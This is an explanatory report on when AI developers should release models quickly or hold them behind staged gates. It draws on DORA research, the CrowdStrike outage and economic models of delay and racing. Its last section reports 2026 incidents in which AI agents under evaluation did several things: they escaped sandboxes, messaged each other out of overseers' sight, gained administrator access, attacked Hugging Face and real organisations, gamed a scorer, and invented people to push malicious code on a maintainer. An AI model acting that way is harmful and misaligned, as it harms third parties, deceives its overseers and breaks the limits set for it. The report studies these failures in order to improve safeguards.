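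DORA's data comes mainly from people's reports about their own work. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, conducted between 13 June and 21 July 2025, and more than 100 hours of qualitative material. DORA now divides its measures into throughput (how many changes get through and how fast) and instability. Instability combines the share of releases that need immediate repair with the share made only because something went wrong in use.

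The researchers then sorted respondents with similar results into seven groups. Two of the groups, each with 20% of respondents, had both high throughput and low instability. DORA cites such teams when it calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth. They at least show that frequent releases don't have to make software unstable.

In the other groups, frequent release and stability did not go together. Another 15% of respondents belonged to teams that worked slowly and had stable systems, good products and little burnout. A further 11% belonged to teams that delivered regular updates but had frequent problems with stability. The two best groups may have shared good automated tests, well-separated systems and skilled staff, which would make frequent release both safer and easier.

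DORA's findings on approval are more directly relevant to gates. They appear in *Accelerate* (2018), a book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim based on the programme's early surveys. Many companies require a manager or change advisory board outside the team to approve each change. Teams under this rule took longer to deliver changes, released less often and were slower to restore service, and their changes failed no less often. The book describes outside approval as "worse than having no change approval process at all", in a passage quoted by Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

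DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports a similar result from 2019 and suggests why. Heavy approval slows delivery, so teams save up their changes and release them in larger batches, which are riskier. When a release fails, the company adds another layer of approval, and the batches grow again. The people approving a change may also be too far from the work to understand what it will do.

DORA's criticism of approval boards counts against having a committee sign off on frontier models from a summary of test results. But DORA still recommends that a colleague check every change, that automated tests run continuously, and that the team identify high-risk changes early and examine them more closely. It also lists putting all changes through the same process as a mistake. A frontier gate that applies only to models with dangerous abilities, and relies on weeks of testing by specialists,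 is closer to this advice than to the boards DORA criticises.

The surveys also can't show that outside approval fails to prevent faults. A company may require a board's approval because its systems are fragile. If the board then brings the failure rate down to the level of other companies, a survey would find no difference, even though the board had prevented failures. In a note in its 2025 edition, DORA says it now speaks of comparisons rather than effects to avoid giving false assurance about causes. A randomised trial, or records of the same teams before and after a change in the rules, would provide better evidence.

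The change fail rate, which is the share of releases that fail, also leaves out the total number of failures and how bad they are. If a team goes from 10 releases a month to 100 and its fail rate drops from 20% to 5%, it has five failures a month instead of two. That's an improvement if each failure now takes only a few minutes to fix, but not if one of them could be a disaster. Ordinary software teams can usually tolerate this, which is partly why the evidence transfers poorly to biological weapons.

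Changes to a model are also hard to split into small steps. Engineers can release one change to a program and leave the rest alone, but further training can alter a model's behaviour in many areas at once, as the GPT-4o update did. After that episode, OpenAI wrote that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". A developer can still make a release smaller by giving the model to fewer people, though this is staged deployment rather than frequent release.

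### Faster software with AI

DORA's more recent work on programming with AI suggests what happens when a team speeds up before its checks do. In 2024, DORA estimated that every 25% increase in AI use was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability. By 2025, 90% of respondents used AI at work, and those who used it more reported higher throughput, but they still reported more instability.

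DORA found no sign that heavy use of AI reduced the harm from unstable delivery. Unstable delivery still went with worse products and more burnout, which could cancel out the gains in speed. DORA was testing a small-scale version of the argument for fast iteration, that instability matters less if a team can also fix things faster.

Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that he wasn't surprised that throughput improved before stability, because there is always pressure to move faster. In a foreword to DORA's 2025 report, Gene Kim compares programming with AI to driving at 50 miles an hour after a lifetime of walking at four. He argues for making feedback and control faster rather than slowing down. In May 2026, DORA published another report, on the returns from AI. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) says the report found that AI without engineering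 excellence "just scales your problems", and mentions a dip in productivity over the first one to three months.

For now, the research programme that supports frequent release also finds that extra speed comes with more failures when testing and review haven't caught up. Teams may well adapt their checks, as they adapted their way of working between 2024 and 2025.

### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024, a single fast release by CrowdStrike, an American security company, caused extensive damage. The company's Falcon software runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of the software went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else, and that customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike did not use these stages for the small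 files that told the software what to look for. It wanted to send those out quickly because attackers change their methods quickly.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out one of these files with an error in it, and Windows computers that received it crashed. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then, more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

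CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the error to a mismatch introduced that February. A new type of file was defined with 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the 21st field contained a wildcard, which accepts anything, in every test and every early file, so the software never read that input. One of the files released on 19 July had a specific value in that field. The program that checked files before release was also written for 21 inputs, so it passed the file. When the software tried to read the 21st input, it read past the end of its list in memory and crashed the operating system.

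This gives fast iteration some support, since the tests had missed the fault, but real use had missed it too. CrowdStrike had sent out four files of the same type in March and April without trouble, and it cited those successes as one reason for trusting the next. They were weak evidence of what would happen when the contents of the file changed.

The analysis lists six findings. Five concern missing checks and tests, and the sixth is that each file should have had a staged rollout. CrowdStrike now tries a file on a small group of machines and watches the results before sending it to progressively larger groups or withdrawing it. It also lets customers decide when and where to accept these files. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected machines, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million.

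Staging would have done very little harm in this case. The file was meant to collect information about possible new attack methods, and the company's account doesn't describe an attack that it had to stop that morning. The crashes also began almost at once, so even a short pause after the first group received the file would have revealed them. During a fast-moving attack, the same pause could leave most customers unprotected, so a security company might reasonably shorten it. That risk justifies having an emergency route with quick checks, but hardly using it for every update.

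CrowdStrike's quick reaction also helped much less than one might expect. Withdrawing the file after 78 minutes protected machines that had not yet received it, but didn't restart those that had crashed. It took ten days, until 29 July, for about 99% of the Windows machines to be back online.

### Delay, defence and the concentration of power

Delay harms people too, although they are harder to identify than the people harmed by an outage. If a model could help researchers find a treatment, people may die during the months in which a developer holds it back. If it could find flaws in software, as GPT-6 Cyber did, holding it back gives attackers more time to find those flaws themselves. A developer that counts only the incidents it causes will miss these losses and tend to delay too long.

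The argument is sound, but it supports different policies for different users. A developer can give a hacking tool to the people who maintain important software before releasing it to the public, which provides much of the defensive benefit with less help to attackers. OpenAI expects that some future models may be too risky to release widely, and says it might limit those models to trusted users or release only the tools and technologies they develop. Delaying a release also mostly postpones its benefits, whereas some harms can't be undone.

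A list of trusted users creates its own problem, because someone has to choose who is on it. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that policies that restrict powerful AI to a few hands concentrate power and make society more fragile, since many people then depend on a few models. They would rather strengthen society's ability to prevent and absorb harm wherever it arises, which they call resilience. For example, email providers can filter out fraudulent messages no matter which model or person wrote them.

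Gates can also favour large companies because the cost of an assessment takes up less of a large budget. A $5 million assessment is 0.5% of a $1 billion development budget and half of a $10 million one. Voluntary frameworks don't currently have this effect, because they bind only the companies that adopt them, which are mostly large. Legal requirements might, though lawmakers can exempt small developers. Any exemption would need a limit, because a small company's model can also become dangerous. Critics also object to the discretion governments would gain over who may release which models.

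When the gate applies matters more here than how strict it is. If a company withholds a model from the public but lets its own staff use it, the company gains a private research advantage, and outsiders can't benefit from the model or look for its faults. People who worry about concentrated power should object to this more than to an earlier gate that also covers internal use.

Resilience seems a good answer to fraud, spam and many software flaws, where defenders see repeated attempts and can improve. It works less well against an attack that needs to succeed only once. Hospitals and vaccine makers can prepare for an engineered disease, but some of that work would take years, and a developer might have good reason to hold back a dangerous ability in the meantime. Resilience and gates are compatible in such a case, because the gate gives defenders time to prepare.

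### Society adapts by contact

OpenAI has long argued that people adjust to AI by using it. Its *Our approach to AI safety* says that society must have time to adjust to more capable systems, and that first-hand experience has brought people into the debate more effectively than descriptions would have. This is plausible, since teachers could hardly have redesigned their homework for a chatbot that had not been released, and a legislator who has used a chatbot will probably ask better questions about it.

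The argument for giving society time to adapt is also an argument against releasing new models too quickly. If schools need a year to adapt to one model and the next arrives after three months, each release may leave them further behind. Defenders of iteration disagree about how much time society has. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. OpenAI expects artificial general intelligence to begin transforming the world within a few years. If OpenAI is right, it has less reason to rely on the gradual adaptation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

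People can also adapt in ways that increase the risk. By April 2025, ChatGPT's users had grown used to confiding in it, which made a change in its personality more dangerous than it would have been a year earlier. They knew from experience how the model usually behaved, but this gave them little protection when OpenAI changed it without an announcement.

### Conditions for learning from mistakes

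The total harm from a fault is roughly the harm per person per day, multiplied by the number of people exposed and the number of days until the developer notices and fixes it. Fast iteration is meant to reduce the number of days, while a staged rollout reduces the number of people. Whether speed is enough depends on three things.

Fast iteration depends on faults being visible, because weekly updates don't help a developer that learns about a fault a year later. A computer crash is obvious immediately, but sycophancy took a weekend to recognise because the people it affected often enjoyed it. Someone who gets useful help with a weapon has good reason not to report it, and user complaints would not reveal a model that hides its intentions.

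Fast iteration requires the damage to stay limited while the developer is still learning. CrowdStrike's customers were separate companies around the world, but that didn't protect them because the same file reached them within the same 78 minutes. AI may also harm people who never chose to use the model, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

A release also has to be reversible, which requires more than being able to restore an earlier version. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o because it had not published the model's weights. OpenAI says that anyone considering publishing weights should allow for the ways a malicious person might modify the model. Even a developer that hosts its own model can withdraw the model but not the instructions that someone has already copied from it.

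These conditions can hold for one part of a model but not another. A developer can change the style of a model's answers every week and rely on user complaints to find problems, while withholding a new ability to attack computer networks until reviewers approve its release.

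## When should slower, staged release reduce harm?

Developers stage a release to find faults while few people are using the model. Whether this works depends on how often a fault appears and how much use the model gets in the first stage.

### What a small release can reveal

Suppose a fault appears in a share p of sessions, and what happens in one session doesn't affect the others. One session passes without the fault with probability 1 − p, and n sessions all do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

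1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure has probability p of occurring in each session, a developer needs about 3/p sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. When p is 1 in 10,000, that is 30,000 sessions, which a thousand testers using the model ten times a day would complete in three days. When p is 1 in 10 million, it is about 30 million sessions, and the same testers would need more than eight years.

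Developers will therefore usually find such rare faults only after a wide release, but a clean first stage makes more common faults unlikely. A fault that affects one session in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of not appearing in 30,000 sessions, so after a clean first stage of that size, the developer can be fairly confident that any remaining fault is rarer. A fault just below that rate would appear about 30 times in a second stage of 300,000 sessions, but about 50,000 times on the first day of a release to everyone, at 500 million sessions a day.

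The formula covers only how often a fault appears, but someone also has to recognise it. If people recognise it one time in ten, the developer needs ten times as many sessions. The early uses must also include whatever triggers the fault, which CrowdStrike's first four files did not.

A developer learns very little from a small release when the first failure would be a catastrophe. Suppose one session in 10 million causes a catastrophe. A trial of 30,000 sessions has a 0.3% chance of causing one, and if nothing happens, the developer has hardly any more reason to think the model is safe. To learn about the risk directly, the developer would have to run so many sessions that a catastrophe became likely.

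Near misses can help because they are more common than catastrophes. If one session in 10 million causes a catastrophe and there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, one session in 100,000 contains a near miss. A trial of 300,000 sessions then has about a 95% chance of revealing at least one. It also has about a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is still far too high, so the developer should look for near misses in isolated tests, where a failure can't do its full damage.

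### The price of delay

Waiting has a cost too. Let b be the benefit a model would bring each week, T the number of weeks of delay, and L the loss if the model causes a disaster. If the delay lowers the probability of that loss from p₀ to p₁, it pays when

(p₀ − p₁)L > bT

Suppose a model would bring $50 million in benefits a week, so that a six-week delay costs $300 million. If the delay lowers the probability of disaster by five percentage points, it is worthwhile only if the disaster would cost more than $6 billion (300 million ÷ 0.05).

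A delay can pass this test and still be too long. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and each week of delay costs $50 million. The first two weeks of checks lower the probability of disaster from 10% to 6%, and the next four lower it only to 5%. The full six weeks pass the test, since they cost $300 million and reduce expected losses by $500 million. But the last four weeks cost $200 million and reduce expected losses by only $100 million, so the developer should stop after two. It should weigh the cost of each additional week against what that week is likely to reveal.

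The cost of delay may also be lower than bT. That estimate is right if a newer model will replace this one on a fixed date, because six weeks of benefit are then lost. If people will use the model for two years whenever it comes out, they get the same $5.2 billion of benefit, but six weeks later. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the delay then costs only about $30 million. Patients who die waiting for a treatment are an exception, because they never get the benefit.

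Nobody knows p₀, p₁ or L for the worst things a frontier model might do. A developer's own revenue, which it can estimate, is a poor measure of b because it leaves out what customers gain beyond the price and includes sales taken from competitors. Suppose two people disagree only about how much six weeks of testing would reduce the probability of a disaster. One expects a fall of five percentage points and would delay release if the disaster would cost more than $6 billion, while the other expects a fall of 0.05 percentage points and would delay only if it would cost more than $600 billion.

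Whether a company delays a release also depends on who bears the loss. If the company in the example keeps the whole weekly benefit but would pay only a tenth of the damage, a delay is in its interest only if the disaster would cost more than $60 billion. If the disaster would cost between $6 billion and $60 billion, the company would release a model that it ought to hold back.

Delay alone doesn't lower the probability of disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Part of the risk builds up each month that a dangerous model exists, and part comes from each step to a more capable one. Safety research reduces both, and its findings also protect later models.

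Suppose a developer pauses for a year at the start of this period but continues its safety research. With Gan's numbers, that research cuts the risk from every later step to about 36% of what it was. The extra year with a somewhat dangerous model adds little risk, so the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%. If the developer learned nothing during the pause, the extra year of exposure would raise the probability slightly, to about 76% by the same equation.

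The 75% and 40% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they aren't evidence of how much a real pause would help. But in general, a delay helps only if researchers, testers or defenders use it to reduce the risk.

Safety researchers may have a lot to do. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a proposal to cap the risk of catastrophe a company may run at 1% per month. Without safety research, the last model in his scenario would carry about 57 times that risk, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times to meet the limit. The same proposal includes an estimate that a rival would catch up in about a year if the leader stopped.

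### Learning with time or with use

People who think society should learn about AI's harms disagree about whether that requires slowing down. Two economic models lead to nearly opposite conclusions, largely because they are based on different assumptions about how people learn.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more powerful the technology has become.

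Their example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it. A sector using the technology at the start therefore has about a 0.5% chance per year of getting stuck with a harmful technology (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5). It should adopt the technology only when the extra output exceeds that chance multiplied by the loss.

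Every year without a disaster is mildly good news. After t years, the probability that one is still to come is

0.2e^(−0.05t) ÷ (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8)

This gives about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Sectors where the possible damage is smallest should therefore adopt first, and adoption should accelerate as confidence grows. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

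In this model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the damage it could do is large. Faster improvement increases the damage if the technology proves harmful, and when future benefits grow quickly, society loses relatively little by waiting a few years for them. But in sectors where the harm would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

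Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies that bear only part of the damage adopt a technology too early, and sometimes in the wrong order. For example, AI-written disinformation might be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for a democracy. One remedy they consider is to allow the technology in less dangerous sectors and ban it in the others until society knows more. This resembles a gate for particular uses and doesn't require holding back every model for decades.

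Their model assumes that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They chose this assumption for simplicity, reasoning that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people find out about harms only by using the technology.

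In Gans's two-period model, a planner decides how widely to use AI in the first period, may learn that it is harmful, and then decides again in the second. Under learning by doing, the chance of discovering a real harm equals the share of society using AI, so if half of society uses it, the chance is 50%. Under lab learning, the chance doesn't depend on how many people use it.

Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, a harmful technology does damage of 4 in each period, and there is a 20% chance that it is harmful. Suppose also that a laboratory would detect the harm half the time, and that both periods count equally. Gans's equations then give these expected values:

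| Use in the first period | Learning by use, can withdraw | Learning by use, cannot withdraw | Lab learning, can withdraw | Lab learning, cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| Half | 0.6 | **0.45** | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Everyone | **1.0** | 0.4 | **0.7** | 0.4 |

With half use, learning by doing and no way to withdraw the technology, the total expected value is 0.45. The first period contributes 0.1, which is half the difference between the benefit of 1 and the expected damage of 0.8. There is then a 10% chance that the planner discovers harm and cannot withdraw the technology, which lowers the expected value by 0.15. Otherwise, the planner extends the technology to everyone, which adds 0.9 in expected benefits minus 0.4 in expected harm that nobody has noticed.

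A staged, partial release is best when the planner can't withdraw the technology and people can learn about it only by using it. If the planner can withdraw it, immediate release to everyone is better. If the planner can't withdraw it but a laboratory can provide the same information, the planner should wait for the laboratory's results.

A more pessimistic planner may also want a trial. If the chance of harm is 30%, full use loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But if the planner can withdraw a harmful technology, the second period is worth 0.7, so the trial is worthwhile. A planner who couldn't withdraw it would lose another 0.2 in the second period.

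Each model seems to fit some kinds of harm. Gans writes that laboratory tests work well for products such as medicines, which behave similarly in a test and in ordinary life. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product, as students do when AI can write their essays. His main examples are lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. He largely sets catastrophic risks aside, so his results are not a reason to release an AI model to find out whether it helps with biological weapons.

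Both accounts can apply to the same frontier model. Its developer must let students use it to find out how they use it, but can learn at least something about its knowledge of pathogens from specialists' laboratory tests. This supports withholding only the dangerous ability while the specialists test it.

### When rivals respond

The argument so far assumes that one decision-maker controls the technology. In practice, a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors, as Bengio and colleagues note. The total risk then depends on what those competitors do.

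Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

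If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is how widely their capabilities can vary. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, each team chooses 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the risk is 80%. The risk rises with more teams or more enmity, and falls when capabilities vary more widely.

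If two teams can see each other's capabilities and one leads by 0.3, the follower can overtake only by setting its safety slightly more than 0.3 below the leader's safety, s. Overtaking gives the follower a payoff of about s − 0.3. Staying behind gives it 0.5s, because the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower values that success at 0.5. Overtaking therefore gives the higher payoff only if s is above 0.6. The leader sets s at 0.6 and wins, and the risk of disaster is 40%.

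What if the leader commits itself to being more careful? By the same rules, the result depends on how much more careful it is:

- At a safety level of 0.7, the follower overtakes with slightly less than 0.4, and the total risk rises to about 60%.
- At 0.9, the follower overtakes with slightly less than 0.6, and the risk stays at about 40%.
- At 1.0, the follower overtakes with slightly less than 0.7, and the risk falls to about 30%.

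A little extra caution by the leader is the worst option here, because the follower can then win, but only by taking large risks. If the leader slows down a lot, the follower can win more safely. The careful team loses the race in all three cases, so it has no commercial reason to slow down.

In this stark model, each team chooses once and only the winner can cause a disaster. But in Gan's model, each company's own research adds to the danger, so one company's restraint directly removes some of it. When three companies race, the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If one almost stops its capability research and the others don't change theirs, the risk falls to about 61%. In the model, however, the others also cut theirs, from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. This is still only 27% of the reduction the three would achieve under a common binding rule.

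Competitors don't always respond this way. Gan finds that they speed up in response to a small amount of restraint if the prize for winning is less than three times what each company would have anyway, and slow down if it is larger. Nobody knows which case describes the AI industry, and Gan fitted his model to an imagined scenario.

It also matters whether competitors can see a company stop. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two companies that each prefer to stop at a certain level of danger if the other does too. If each can see immediately what the other is doing, neither continues past that level, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow. If they find out too slowly, the two may race until disaster. Finding out faster isn't always better, though, because it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

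In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the same economists model two companies that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances steadily. At low risk, both companies race. At intermediate risk, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. At high risk, racing is no longer stable. Restraint is harder to sustain if the companies can hide what they have developed internally, since one could build a large lead before the other noticed.

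In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to what they see, so one company's restraint can spread. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes the race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once, so what they learn about each other is mainly how close the race is.

Companies may go ahead despite the danger if they expect their rivals to do so regardless. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that competitors will deploy early if the winner's advantage is large enough, however bad the shared disaster would be. A company has little to gain from holding back if it expects to suffer the disaster either way.

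*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a simulated AI race took more unsafe options when they fell behind. The players were volunteers, mostly from South Africa and Poland, and had much less at stake than an AI company would.

### Where staging should work

Staging should help most with a fault that a small group is likely to encounter, that does limited damage each time, and that would be hard to undo after a wide release. CrowdStrike's faulty file was an almost ideal example. The developer also needs someone who monitors the first group and can stop the next stage.

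If a fault is easy to notice and cheap to reverse, as with the layout of a chatbot's answers, staging mostly delays the benefits.

If the first failure could be a catastrophe, releasing to fewer people reduces the number of chances for it to happen but provides little reassurance. The developer has to gather evidence of safety before anyone outside has access, from isolated tests, attacks on the safeguards and near misses. Waiting six months without doing this work does not make the release safer.

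Competition matters most for dangers that rivals can reproduce. A developer can reduce the accidents its own model causes by releasing it carefully, whatever its competitors do. But if a competitor will offer the same hacking ability in two months, withholding it from the public gives software companies about two months to fix flaws in their products. The value of that delay depends on whether those companies get early access to the model and how many flaws they can fix in that time.

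## Why did safety frameworks not prevent the incidents of 2026?

Developers apply their fullest safeguards when they release a model, but the best-documented incidents of 2026 happened earlier, while developers or outside testers were training models or measuring their capabilities. In some cases, there was no safeguard. In others, people had set one up wrongly or deliberately switched it off. At OpenAI, staff saw warnings and let the work continue.

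### A breach that nobody noticed

In June 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating searched Australian government websites for answers. On 18 June it accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learnt of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. OpenAI says the model accessed no personal health records.

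OpenAI's requirements for releasing a model didn't yet apply, because the model was still in testing. Real-time monitoring would have helped more. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company now monitors models in testing this way, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. If OpenAI had done so in June, it would have had about three weeks' warning before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

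The victim was also unlikely to notice the breach. Kwon called it "not super-sophisticated" but agreed that it might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state websites.

### The attack on Hugging Face

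The July attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never meant to release, and the research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had switched off the filters it uses for customers because they would have hidden part of what the models could do, which left the sandbox as the main barrier.

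The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. But they all used the same internal service to install software, and they began leaving messages for each other on it. They also reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the service. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They got into the company's production systems and took a limited amount of private data.

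Most of these agents were stuck. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the answers without doing the tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got the answers, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. OpenAI gives more emphasis to the agents' search for solutions.

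OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. This is also a problem for the gate that such tests inform, because a model could have scored high without doing the hacking the test was meant to measure.

OpenAI traces the behaviour to training. In its technical report, it describes agents that were rewarded for solutions they reached by tampering with their surroundings, including on some tasks that were impossible to do as intended. Tampering became more common over one of the training runs used to produce the research model, but OpenAI measured this only afterwards, by reviewing the records. Reviewing the model's conduct during training, as well as its abilities, might have revealed the problem before ExploitGym began.

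There were also more obvious warnings:

- In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the board. The staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the shared service, OpenAI took it offline and found that they had gained administrator access. It closed the holes it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way out.

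On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

The decisions of 27 June and 7 July were effectively gates, since people with the power to stop the tests considered the evidence and let them continue. But no rule set out what those people had to know first. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July problem did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. If they had needed to explain, before restarting, how the agents were communicating, they would probably have found the team that had seen the message board in May. Repairing the known flaws was not enough, because the agents then used new ones.

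OpenAI also had a suitable safeguard in its automated monitors, which read models' reasoning. It used them in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved them with hindsight, so the ones it had in July might have done worse.

The outside investigation supports only part of this account. Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for METR and one for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigation covered how the agents under investigation behaved between 7 and 13 July. It did not cover the earlier incidents in training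 or OpenAI's handling of the warnings, so information about those comes mostly from the company itself.

### An open connection at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

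All six runs took place in, or in contact with, an environment run by Irregular, a company that tests models for Anthropic. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. When Claude couldn't reach its fictional target, or found something that looked useful, it targeted real systems. In one case it obtained several hundred rows of a company's data, and in another it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

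A gate that required a sealed test environment would not have stopped this, because everyone thought the environment was sealed. Someone had to test the connection to find out that it wasn't. Nobody was watching the runs live either, and occasional checks of the transcripts would have been unlikely to help. About one run in 23,500 was affected, so a person who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing an affected one.

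The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was in a real company's systems and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet but returned to the view that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, broke into its target, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic finds this mildly encouraging but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

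Its count soon went up. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported a fourth case of unauthorised access on 10 September.

Less information is available about the incidents involving Meta and Google. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that Meta has also disclosed an agent that left a test environment and reached an outside organisation. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* mentions an unsanctioned attempt to hack a nonprofit with Google's Gemini agents. These reports suggest that the problem extended beyond two companies, but they give too little detail to establish which safeguard failed.

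### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

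AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, both common practice in such tests, so nothing had broken down in the way it had at OpenAI or Anthropic. It had judged that risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough. It had no monitoring built for the exercise, and its general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, so this was a near miss.

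Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5 (21%), and the other was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The runs were not independent, because some agents left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the gap in rates may not reflect a difference between the models. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, most of them from one agent.

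### Were the gates in the wrong place?

In the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI cases, the models ran without the filters that protect the public versions. Anthropic says those filters would have blocked what its models did. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its customer set-up could reduce models' tendency to attack infrastructure to less than 1% of what it was in testing. Both companies have an interest in showing that their products are safe, but their claims are plausible and support the view that the gates came too late.

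Most of the frameworks do set conditions for halting development, but those conditions generally depend on a model reaching a very dangerous level of ability, such as OpenAI's Critical level. Much of the damage in 2026 took little skill, with Claude gaining access through things like weak passwords.

The Hugging Face agents came closer to that level, since they found previously unknown flaws in two companies' software. But OpenAI was running the test to find out how capable the models were, and safeguards that depend on a test's result can't protect people during the test. The developer therefore has to contain the model from the start of testing, as if it were as dangerous as it could plausibly be.

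An earlier gate would still not have been enough by itself. Anthropic would have passed it because of a false belief about its network, and OpenAI's staff could have stopped on 27 June but didn't. Both companies also needed evidence that their barriers worked and a rule for what to do when the barriers failed.

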